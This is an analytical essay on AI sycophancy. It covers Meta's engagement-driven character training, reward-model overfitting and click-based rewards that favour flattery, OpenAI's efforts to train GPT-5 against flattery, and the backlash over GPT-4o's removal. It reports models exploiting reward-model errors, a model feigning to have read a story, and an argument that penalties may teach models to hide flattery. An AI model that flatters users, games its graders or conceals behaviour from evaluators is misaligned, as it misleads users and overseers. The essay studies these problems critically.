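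About 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior, and about 9.5% expressed negative ones. Around 8% concerned instructions for making the model less sycophantic, and 1.4% raised worries about addiction. The researchers found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so these percentages do not describe ChatGPT's users in general. The figures for positive and negative feelings are also rough, because the researchers estimated them with a list of positive and negative words, which can easily misread a sentence such as "I would love it to stop praising me".

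The testimony deserves serious attention, especially from people who had nobody else to talk to. But much of it is about comfort, which a model can give without endorsing what the user did. It can acknowledge a feeling by saying "That sounds exhausting" without adding "You were right to cut off your sister," which judges a dispute after hearing one side. A therapist can likewise follow Rogers's principle of accepting the person while questioning the person's choices.

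Experiments support part of the users' case. In a study of single conversations by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated a flattering GPT-4o above a neutral version for emotional support and for its effect on their self-esteem. It was no better as a source of information. In the three-week trial, people continued to feel better after flattering conversations, but the flattering version did not improve their well-being more than the neutral one did. The main effects were no different for people with weaker social ties, who might have been expected to gain most. However, the trial drew on the general population, so it provides little evidence about people in the middle of a crisis. Zhang and colleagues cite several other studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness or made people feel heard, and others that link them to greater loneliness.

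There is better evidence that a moderately flattering model can still give good advice. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the decisions people made after talking to the ordinary chatbot with those they made without one. On average, the conversations moved people away from their initial leaning and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers they asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to strengthen people's initial leaning. When the chatbot flattered more, its moderating effect almost disappeared, which suggests that people had benefited from the information in its answers, not the praise.

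## Ways to use user feedback without rewarding flattery

If people benefit from the information in a chatbot's answers and not from the praise, a developer needs a way to learn from users' reactions without teaching the model to flatter. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public record of how hard this is, although Meta's aim was different: it wanted people to use its AI characters more. The paper describes how Meta trained the models behind these characters, which people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team built 15 versions from Meta's Llama models, and tested the last eight on the public after the launch in July 2024.

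### Breadth and depth

The team judged each public version by two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active:

Breadth = (1/n) · Σᵢ [(1/D) · Σ_d Y(i, d)]

Here n is the number of users in the group and D is the number of days in the test. Y(i, d) is 1 if user i talked to a character on day d and 0 otherwise. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all:

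Depth = Σᵢ S(i) / Σᵢ A(i)

S(i) is user i's total use during the test, such as the number of messages sent, and A(i) is 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a group has four users. Over a week, one is active on seven days and sends 100 messages, one is active on four days and sends 30, one is active on three days and sends 20, and one never appears. Breadth is 14 active days out of a possible 28, or 50%. Depth is 150 messages divided by the three active users, or 50. If the person who sent 20 messages stops using the characters, breadth falls to 39% but depth rises to 65, because depth excludes inactive users. A company that looked only at depth could mistake the loss of its casual users for progress.

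Breadth is closely related to daily active users. In a group of 1,000 people with a breadth of 50%, an average of 500 are active each day. An 8.8% gain in breadth therefore means 8.8% more daily active users among the people in the test.

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test for each new version, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one, and calculated the percentage change in both measures. The table also shows win rates from the reward models.

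| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, internal traffic | Win rate, user traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.38% | +3.52% | 49.7% | 52.2% |
| V9 | +1.73% | +1.38% | 59.4% | 53.6% |
| V10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| V11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 43.7% | 70.7% |
| V13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 57.3% | 58.8% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
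| V15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 50.3% | 55.7% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but in their detailed results only six did. Each measure rose in seven versions, though not the same seven. Only V10, V11, V13 and V14 improved both by more than the margin of error. Some of the gains also had little to do with conversation. V9 let users ask for pictures, and V10 let the model send them unprompted, which the team considered the main reason V10 did better.

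Even so, these are large effects for changes to a model already in use. It is less certain that they last, because a seven-day test could miss a decline like the one Kirk and colleagues found over four weeks.

### How V12 failed

Meta could not train on breadth and depth directly, because nobody can calculate how a small change to one response would alter a person's use of an app over a week. Instead, it trained reward models as proxies. Trained annotators read conversations with the characters or held their own, and picked the more engaging of two responses. The main reward model learned to predict their choices. Meta used this model as a reward in reinforcement learning and as an offline test. The test measured the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the reward model scores the new version's response above the old version's.

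On prompts from real users, V12's reward-model win rate against the previous version was 70.7%, the highest of any version. But V12 barely changed breadth among those users and lowered depth by 2.9%. On internal traffic from contractors, researchers and content specialists, its win rate was only 43.7%.

Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and becomes unreliable on responses unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores highest, so with enough training it produces responses that the reward model overrates. The team's reward models were not very reliable to begin with. One trained on data up to mid-November 2024, a week before V12's release, correctly predicted annotators' choices in the next batch of live chats only 54.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

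After V12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, aiming for 60%, and to treat a large gap between win rates on internal and user traffic as a warning. The limit is unusual because it makes a very high score a reason to distrust a model, but the case for the exact number is weak. V11 and V14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful versions, and Nie and colleagues put the limit at 70% elsewhere in their account. The gap between internal and user traffic distinguishes V12 more clearly, at 27 percentage points compared with at most about 11 for any other version. Both rules are based on only one failure, so they are no more than sensible precautions.

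### Why thumbs-up clicks made a poor reward

Meta also collected user signals and trained small models to predict whether a response would draw a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart or written feedback, or whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and for continuing were fairly good for comparing finished models, and usually scored the same version higher as the main reward model did. But Nie and colleagues found them unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning for several reasons.

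Users often click thumbs up only when they get a final answer, and few reward a clarifying question. Someone who wants help with an apology may need the model to ask what happened first, but a model trained on these ratings would learn to skip the question and write a long apology based on guesswork.

Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the reward model associates approval with pleasantries. Nie and colleagues describe this as reproducing the sycophancy problem OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. This route to flattery differs slightly from the one usually suggested, because users may have clicked because they enjoyed the earlier conversation, even if they didn't like the pleasantries.

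The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between activities, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A reward model can therefore predict ratings quite well by recognizing the activity, without learning to judge the response. It can also give too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages, because a cheerful user is likely to approve of whatever comes next.

Meta's characters are mostly for entertainment, so these patterns may be weaker in ChatGPT, which many people use to fix code or write a letter. OpenAI has not published a similar analysis of its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

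### Ranking candidates instead of rewarding clicks

Meta continued to use the thumbs-up and continuation signals, but only to help rank candidate responses. For each prompt, a suitable model wrote several responses. The reward model scored them, the user signals provided additional scores, and the best response entered the training data if it passed a minimum score. Meta then trained the next version to imitate the selected responses.

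Selecting the best of several responses limits how far a flawed signal can push the model. With eight candidates from the same model, a response can be at most eight times as likely to be selected as it was to appear in a single attempt, because the system can only select something the model has written. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling and can make a rare kind of response dominant. But Shapira and colleagues found that selecting the best of several answers still increases sycophancy where the reward favors agreement, and the effect can accumulate when each new version learns from the selected responses of the last.

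Meta also compared how often superficial features such as lists, emojis or stock phrases appeared in the preferred and rejected responses in its training data, and filtered out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. A developer could do the same with praise. If 30% of preferred responses opened with a compliment and only 20% of rejected ones did, the reward model would probably learn to favor compliments, and the developer could balance the data before training. But some compliments are deserved, so balancing by a simple count would also remove honest praise.

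One of Meta's experiments suggests that correcting the reward isn't always enough to stop an unwanted habit. The team removed every emoji from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not affect the reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was imitating the emoji-filled earlier turns of the conversations it trained on. Praise could spread the same way, so a developer that trains on old conversations with a flattering model may need to remove the flattery from them as well as correct the reward.

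### Protecting engagement is not protecting users

All these safeguards protect Meta's engagement figures. Meta regarded V12 as a failure because people used it less, not because it had harmed or misled anyone. Suppose a character keeps agreeing with a lonely man who believes his colleagues are plotting against him. If he comes back every day and writes more each time, breadth and depth both rise. If annotators on both kinds of traffic also find the responses moderately more engaging, the win rates would stay within the limit and none of Meta's guardrails would detect a problem.

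For safety, the team used classifiers to block unsafe prompts and responses, and testers tried to provoke bad behavior before each release. The team also tracked the tone of responses, but none of the measures it lists would show whether users were better off. The share of responses with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in the first version to 63.0% in the eighth, which Nie and colleagues count as an improvement. It may well have been one, since a character that lectures people is tiresome. But a model that praised everything would score even higher, and Meta reports no measure of sycophancy that would show whether the rise came from less lecturing or more flattery.

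The engineering lessons still apply, because even a company that had a good measure of benefit to users would need the same caution about reward models that score too well.

### Training GPT-5 against sycophancy

A more direct remedy is to measure flattery and penalize it. After the April rollback, OpenAI promised to refine its core training techniques. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it scored the model's responses to conversations representative of real use for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) adds that the company also used examples that would normally lead to excessive agreement and taught the model to answer them differently.

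In the earlier business plan example, user approval had a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scored 0.66 and the candid one 0.64, and training produced flattery 60% of the time. If the developer applies such a penalty, subtracting 0.1 from the score of any response that a grader marks as sycophantic, the flattering answer falls to 0.56 and its share after training drops to about 17%. User approval keeps its full weight, so the model can still learn which explanations people find clear. But the result depends on the grader, and if it also marks deserved praise as sycophantic, the model will learn to withhold praise from people with good plans.

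In the offline evaluation, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI's announcement describes the first two figures as a fall from 14.5% of replies to less than 6%. The prompts were designed to elicit flattery, so these are not the rates in everyday use.

OpenAI also sampled responses from early A/B tests with live users. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This is better evidence than the offline score because it comes from real conversations, and the two results agree fairly well. But OpenAI called the measurement preliminary and published only the relative change. If 1% of GPT-4o's responses were sycophantic, a 69% reduction would leave about 0.3%, and someone who received 100 responses a week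 would encounter flattery about once every three weeks. If the starting rate were 10%, they would encounter it about three times a week.

OpenAI also did not say whether the same grader, or a similar one, produced both the training reward and the final scores. If so, the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that grader recognizes. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that penalizing flattery may teach a model to conceal it, which would be more dangerous than flattery everyone can see. But the post concedes that making such obnoxious flattery subtler is a large improvement in the short term. Scores from experts who played no part in the training would help show whether flattery had decreased or only become harder to notice, especially if the experts looked for selective omissions as well as compliments.

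OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that less sycophancy can sometimes mean lower user satisfaction. It said that other improvements had made up for this, but gave no satisfaction figures. Many users still disliked GPT-5, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* observed that the release had revealed how strong a bond even people without delusions can form with a model.

OpenAI kept learning from user signals. GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that chose between them. OpenAI trained the router on measured correctness, which responses people preferred, and when they switched models themselves. This is a safer use of preferences than rewarding the wording of answers. The router can only choose between models that were both trained against sycophancy, so at worst it favors the more flattering one.

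For some conversations, OpenAI relied on specialists' judgment instead of users'. In October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. A person in the middle of a delusion is a poor judge of whether a reply helped, so expert judgment is the better signal in such cases. But expert review is expensive and can cover only a tiny share of what ChatGPT writes, so in practice experts have to write criteria for an automated grader to apply.

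### A penalty that only cancels the increase

How large should a penalty on flattery be? Shapira and colleagues derive an answer from their theory of how optimizing against a biased reward amplifies sycophancy. They look for the smallest change to ordinary training that prevents the model from endorsing false beliefs more often than it did before. The corrected reward for a prompt that contains a false belief is:

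r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) · A(x, y)

As before, A(x, y) is 1 if the response endorses the user's belief and 0 if it corrects it. The size of the penalty is:

λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over the starting model's agreeing responses, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If training would not increase agreement on that prompt, the penalty is zero.

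If every agreeing response scores 0.9 and every correcting one scores 0.8, the penalty is exactly the difference, 0.1. When scores vary, the penalty can differ from the gap between the averages. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time, and all its correcting responses score 0.85. Half of its agreeing responses score 0.7 and half score 1.0, so they also average 0.85. A developer who compared averages would see no bias. But with β at 20, training concentrates on the responses that score 1.0, and the rate of agreement rises from 50% to about 91%. The formula gives a penalty of about 0.115, which brings the rate back to 50%.

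Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that satisfy this condition, theirs is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The correction should therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model learned from people's preferences. But it leaves the model as sycophantic as it was at the start, so in the example the model still endorses a false belief half the time. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to flatter less than GPT-4o, so a penalty of this size might not have been enough.

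Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be far too slow, and the results might not carry over to new prompts. The researchers therefore propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which holds the average rate of agreement steady. Agreement could still rise on some questions if it fell on others, including questions about medication, where agreeing with a false belief could do harm.

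Both forms need a reliable detector of undeserved agreement. Recognizing that a user has the wrong capital for Australia is easy, but it is much harder to decide whether "I can see why you felt you had to leave" endorses a decision or only acknowledges a feeling. The detector will make mistakes, and a model in training will tend to find and exploit them, as V12 did with Meta's reward model. Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction on a real model, but they cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. It is still unknown how much usefulness the minimal penalty preserves compared with a cruder one.

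### Sycophancy scores after GPT-5

OpenAI published less about sycophancy in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which accompanied ChatGPT's new default model in May, includes no sycophancy score among its safety results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that replaced it in August, does not include one either. OpenAI may well have continued to test for sycophancy internally, as it promised in May 2025, but outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether the newer models flatter people more or less than GPT-5 did.

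The nearest published measure is for emotional reliance. OpenAI simulates long conversations with difficult users and measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 98.7%, the original GPT-5.5 Instant 96.5%, its June update 98.9% and the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol 96.1%. OpenAI considered the last two scores comparable, and saw no increase in undesirable responses in tests with live users. Because the simulated conversations are deliberately hard, the scores do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use. They also don't measure flattery, since a model can call a hopeless restaurant plan brilliant without encouraging anyone to depend on it emotionally.

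OpenAI has continued to adjust ChatGPT's tone in response to complaints. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced the default model released in March, promises fewer caveats, less moralizing and fewer unwarranted assumptions about how users feel. It gives figures for the reduction in factual errors but none for sycophancy. In one example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model opens by telling them they are "not broken", and OpenAI commends the new one for leaving this out. Yet the new reply includes the heading "You might not be the problem" and suggests that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", such as thoughtful and emotionally deep ones.

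As in this example, a developer can learn exactly which phrase irritates people from written complaints, but not from a thumbs-down. However, people rarely complain about flattery they enjoy, so fixing what they complain about will remove clumsy reassurance and leave the more agreeable kind.

### Changing the goal

Better rewards may not help much if the company still chooses between finished models by how often people return. In its August 2025 statement on what it optimizes ChatGPT for, OpenAI put whether users accomplish what they came for ahead of how much time they spend, and treated return visits as a sign of usefulness. It argued that if ChatGPT really helps people, they will want it to do more for them and will keep subscribing. OpenAI also proposed to test itself by asking whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support.

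9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) summarized the policy as measuring success by return visits rather than session length. This leaves out OpenAI's first criterion, whether users accomplished what they came for. The omission is understandable, because OpenAI named the periods over which it tracks return visits but did not explain how it would assess the first criterion.

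The most visible change that day was a break reminder that appeared during long sessions. It told users they had been chatting for a while and asked whether it was a good time to stop. Its two buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". 9to5Mac compared it to the reminders on streaming services and social networks. A year later, OpenAI still described break prompts as one of its protections for teenagers.

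Reminders may help people who lose track of time, although OpenAI published no results on how many users stop when they see one. They do little about flattery, because a man who gets five minutes of praise for his restaurant plan every morning will never see one. They also cost OpenAI very little, because its subscriptions charge a flat fee. Since reminders need not reduce how many users return each day, they are weak evidence that OpenAI would give up something it values for its users' sake.

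Another change in the August statement was more relevant to sycophancy. When someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and help weigh the arguments without giving a verdict. This avoids siding with the user after hearing only one side of a dispute. But it can fail someone whose partner is violent, who needs clear safety advice rather than a balanced list of considerations.

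### Asking again later

OpenAI said in the same statement that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it did not describe a method. One reasonable design would be to randomly assign users to two versions of the model, identify those who asked for advice, and survey a sample of them two months later. The survey would ask whether they had followed the advice, what had happened, and whether they would want the same kind of answer again.

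Such a survey need not be very large. Suppose 2,000 users of each version reply, and 10% of those with the old model regret following its advice, compared with 13% of those with the new one. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI could also avoid delaying every launch by two months if it released the new model and kept a small random group on the old one for comparison, although it would then learn of any harm only after most users had been exposed to it.

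The larger problem is that people whose plans failed may ignore the survey, and some will never discover that the advice was bad. A woman who cut off her sister on ChatGPT's recommendation may be satisfied with her decision because nobody has challenged it since. Following up on private conversations also requires consent, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse. A delayed survey should therefore supplement a sycophancy test and expert review.

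### What would show that the goal governs decisions

A stated goal matters most when it conflicts with something else the company wants. The best evidence that OpenAI follows its stated goal would be a version of ChatGPT that brought more users back each day in an A/B test but did worse on sycophancy or later benefit to users, and that OpenAI rejected before the public could complain. When staff doubts about HH conflicted with good results from users, OpenAI launched it. GPT-5 is evidence in the company's favor, since OpenAI trained it against flattery knowing that satisfaction might suffer. But OpenAI also reported offsetting gains, so it may not have had to choose.

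Outsiders will rarely hear about a model that OpenAI rejects. The company could make its priorities easier to check by publishing a launch rule before it knows the test results. For example, it could commit not to launch any default model whose rate of sycophantic answers is more than one percentage point above its predecessor's, however many people return to it. An independent auditor could confirm that OpenAI followed the rule without revealing its usage figures. OpenAI would also have to report results from the same sycophancy test for every default model, including those that do worse than their predecessors. It published a score for GPT-5, when the result was good, but outsiders can't tell from occasional scores like that how the company responds to a bad one.

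## The removal and return of GPT-4o in August 2025

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and began removing the models it replaced. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o, but many people immediately wanted the older model back. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore it for subscribers.

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes that list eight models for retirement, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o3. Users kept their old conversations, but a new model answered in them. Someone halfway through writing a novel with GPT-4o, for example, would continue it with GPT-5.

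*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) puts GPT-4o's time as ChatGPT's default model at 451 days. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. OpenAI gave ordinary ChatGPT users no notice before removing the model. Businesses on the Enterprise plan could use the old models for about another week, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which connects their own software to OpenAI's models.

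### A router in place of a menu

Until then, ChatGPT had offered paying users a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess", Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. The vast majority of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only used the default, Heath reports in *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, a Verge article based on an interview with Nick Turley. Willison points out that many people therefore missed a year of progress. A subscriber with a hard statistics problem might ask GPT-4o without knowing that o3 would do better.

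The new router made this choice for each message. OpenAI says the choice depends on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and any explicit request from the user. A question about the capital of Australia would probably go to the fast model, while a request to find the error in a proof would go to the slower reasoning model. Adding "think hard about this" could send an easier question to the reasoning model too. Once people reached their usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. Subscribers could still select the reasoning model themselves.

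The router is trained partly on users' switches between models. If the fast model gives a hasty answer about a rental contract, and the user switches to the reasoning model and asks again, that switch is evidence that the router should have chosen the reasoning model. At launch, only subscribers could select the reasoning model from the menu, so the router probably learned more from their switches than from those of free users.

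Some models behind the router also cost less to run than others, and some users suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to the cheaper ones. Platformer argued that people have little reason to trust a company to choose the model when it saves money by picking the weaker one. OpenAI did not publish how often the router chose each model, so outsiders could not check whether the users were right.

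The router also broke on launch day. In an X post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman wrote that it had been down for much of Thursday, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Goldman that the router might also be sending parts of one query to different models and combining answers that didn't quite agree, though he could not confirm this. Some of the people who found GPT-5 disappointing that day were therefore reacting partly to the router failure.

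### The reversal

On Friday 8 August, Altman and colleagues took questions about GPT-5 on Reddit, and the thread soon filled with complaints. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". According to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*, Altman replied that the image was evocative and that he was working on something. Shortly before noon Pacific time, he promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus users and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". On X, he also promised to double Plus users' GPT-5 limits and to show more clearly which model was answering.

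Ticong (2025) reports in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* that by Monday, Plus users could reach GPT-4o by turning on the "show legacy models" setting. On the evening of Tuesday 12 August, Altman announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu by default for all paying users. *OpenAI to stop removing older models after 4o user outcry* (Gülen, 2025) shows Altman's post dated 13 August, probably because of the time difference.

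According to VentureBeat, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise and Edu users, but not for free users. Paying users could also use a setting to access o3 and GPT-4.1. OpenAI restored GPT-4.5 only on the $200 Pro plan because, as Altman wrote, "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. OpenAI also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes for GPT-5, which partly reversed its decision to leave that choice to the router.

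Altman promised that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed GPT-4o again, though he did not say how much. Turley told Heath that people would get a warning like those OpenAI already gave developers and business customers. When the company retired the model in February 2026, it announced the date about two weeks ahead.

OpenAI also promised to make GPT-5 warmer but still less annoying "to most users" than GPT-4o. In the longer term, it wanted to let users adjust the tone themselves. But users did not always separate warmth from flattery. Ticong reports that some liked GPT-4o because it could sound supportive or even complimentary. If OpenAI had simply asked users which version of GPT-5 felt warmer, their answers might have led it to restore some of the flattery it had just trained out.

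### What people said they had lost

Many of the complaints were practical. People who relied on ChatGPT for work had spent months learning which instructions gave good results with GPT-4o, and those instructions could give quite different results with GPT-5. One creative professional quoted in Lai's *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) called losing the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Others said replies were too short or they hit usage limits too quickly, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025). More time to adapt and higher limits would have addressed many of these complaints.

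Writers more often objected to the quality of GPT-5's work. Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and roleplay, and didn't need "a pro coding model". *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to new models, paraphrases another user's complaint that GPT-4o had noticed symbolism, irony and subtext in their fiction without prompting, whereas GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it clearly had not.

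OpenAI had called GPT-5 its "most capable writing collaborator yet". It may have been better at writing a single poem but worse at collaborating on a long project. Outsiders also can't easily judge how good GPT-4o's critiques were, because a sycophantic model will praise a story for depth it lacks. But inventing a response to an unread story is clearly a failure, however good or bad GPT-4o's critiques were.

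After OpenAI removed GPT-4o, one user wrote on Reddit, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning," according to Fortune (2025). In a post that received 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Some users had given the model a name and did not accept GPT-5 as the same companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one told OpenAI in a post that Lai quotes. But members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners discussed ways to carry a companion over to a new model, and some reportedly succeeded, according to *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025).

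In 2023, the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, removed the app's erotic roleplay. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts about that change and about the switch to GPT-5. Both caused a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and showed more signs of poor mental health. This is unsurprising, since people use Replika for companionship and ChatGPT for many purposes.

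Finally, people objected to having no say. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent snatching away a child's plate. Even someone who preferred GPT-5 for most tasks could resent losing the choice, especially after paying for a plan that had included GPT-4o. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, one user claimed that the company had assured them in writing in June that GPT-4o would remain available after GPT-5 came out.

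### Studies of #keep4o

Supporters of GPT-4o gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, analyzed reactions from the first two days, mostly on X. Lai studied posts with the hashtag from the first nine days, and Wu followed the hashtag for eight months.

| Study | Posts | Period | Languages | Who classified the posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naito | 150 | 8–9 August 2025 | Japanese and English | The author and GPT-5 Thinking |
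| Lai | 1,482 | 6–14 August 2025 | English | Two human coders |
| Wu | 61,846 | August 2025 to March 2026 | 38 languages | GPT-4o mini, using the author's categories |

Lai's study is the most careful of the three about August. Two coders read every post and decided whether it fitted each of ten descriptions, such as treating the model as a companion or depending on it for productivity. They agreed on about 95% of these decisions. About 27% of posts expressed attachment to the model, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both. The coders also marked 33% of posts as treating GPT-4o as more than a tool, so the 27% must exclude some of those posts, and a broader definition of attachment would have produced a higher figure.

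Lai also used word lists to investigate whether losing the choice of model turned private grievances into demands for rights. Rights language, such as "consent" or "user control", appeared in 15% of posts with little or no language about a loss of choice, and in 52% of posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced". However, the second group contained only 31 posts, and part of the link may come from overlap between the lists. For example, "removed without consent" counted as coercive language, and "consent" counted as rights language.

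When Lai compared the word lists with the coders' judgments, the lists had picked up only 12% of the posts that described an explicit or forced loss of choice. The published accuracy figures imply that the coders saw this complaint in about 340 posts, or 23% of the total. That is close to the share expressing attachment, so #keep4o was about losing a choice as well as grieving for a chatbot.

Wu found a similar mixture in a larger set of posts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its responses, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Each post could count toward two reasons. Among the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or accept responsibility, 42% called for access to the model, and only about 1% called for compensation or another specific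 remedy.

These percentages are less certain than Lai's. Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder who had not helped design the categories. The posts also extend past the February 2026 retirement, when the movement was most active, so they do not describe August alone.

Naito found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. He suggests that people in Japan more often define themselves through their relationships, while English speakers turned to protest and jokes. With about 75 posts in each language, the gap could also reflect who happened to post in those two days. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with Lai's figures, which cover only English.

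None of the three studies can show how many ChatGPT users wanted GPT-4o back. People who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the #keep4o hashtag. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts in Lai's collection. The posts in Wu's collection came from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 people who used ChatGPT each week. Most people who miss a product never post about it, so the true number was surely larger, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

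In October 2026, the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位) reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* that GPT-4o's supporters were still campaigning. One of them had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that people could run it without the company's help.

### Altman on attachment

Altman seemed surprised by the reaction. In an X post quoted by Platformer, he wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on in their workflows, but did not say whether OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o for those who loved it.

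At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman admitted that the company had "screwed some things up in the rollout". According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI had assumed that almost everyone would welcome a better model. Altman said that only "a very small percentage" of people had parasocial relationships with a model, which are one-sided bonds like those fans form with celebrities. Asked whether he had grieved for GPT-4o himself, he said, "I had not an ounce of that."

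A very small percentage of ChatGPT's users can still be many people; 0.1% would be 700,000 a week. Altman gave no figure, and any figure would depend on how OpenAI distinguished fondness from dependence.

He had also worried publicly about people trusting ChatGPT too much. Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* quotes him as saying that collectively deciding to live as AI tells us "feels bad and dangerous". Three days before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It restored the model for paying users a few days later, and people still dispute why.

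### Was it about money?

The title of the Windows Central article compares GPT-4o to a free sample that gets people hooked before the seller starts charging. Several facts fit this comparison. OpenAI had given GPT-4o to everyone but returned it only to people who paid, starting with the $20 plan, which gave free users who missed it a reason to subscribe. Some Reddit commenters also said they had canceled their subscriptions, and Altman reversed course on the same day.

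The evidence on cancellations is thin. Ticong relies only on what commenters said, and OpenAI, which could see whether cancellations were rising, published no figures. If all 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection had canceled a Plus plan, OpenAI would have lost about $125,000 a month, a trivial sum for a company of its size. The protest threatened its income only if many more users were ready to cancel without posting about it.

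Altman told reporters that API revenue had roughly doubled in the 48 hours after GPT-5's release. The API serves developers, so that figure does not show whether users canceled their ChatGPT plans. It is also unlikely that OpenAI removed GPT-4o in order to sell it, since paying customers at first lost access too.

Keeping an old model running also costs money. OpenAI has to keep chips available for it, and if few people use the model, some of those chips will stand idle. OpenAI has not said what GPT-4o cost to serve, but Altman warned of a capacity shortage that same week. Turley told Heath that the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing" and that OpenAI had wanted to make ChatGPT simpler. Even if that is true of the removal, cost may well have influenced the terms of the return. OpenAI was open about cost determining who got GPT-4.5, and cost would be an ordinary reason to leave out free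 users, who paid no subscription.

### Was it about choice?

A more generous reading is that OpenAI respected adults who knew what they wanted. It restored GPT-4o, which it considered more sycophantic than GPT-5, along with other old models. There is a good argument for doing so. Most people who liked GPT-4o were not delusional or dependent, and someone who enjoys its company or finds it better for fiction can reasonably object when a company decides they should prefer something else.

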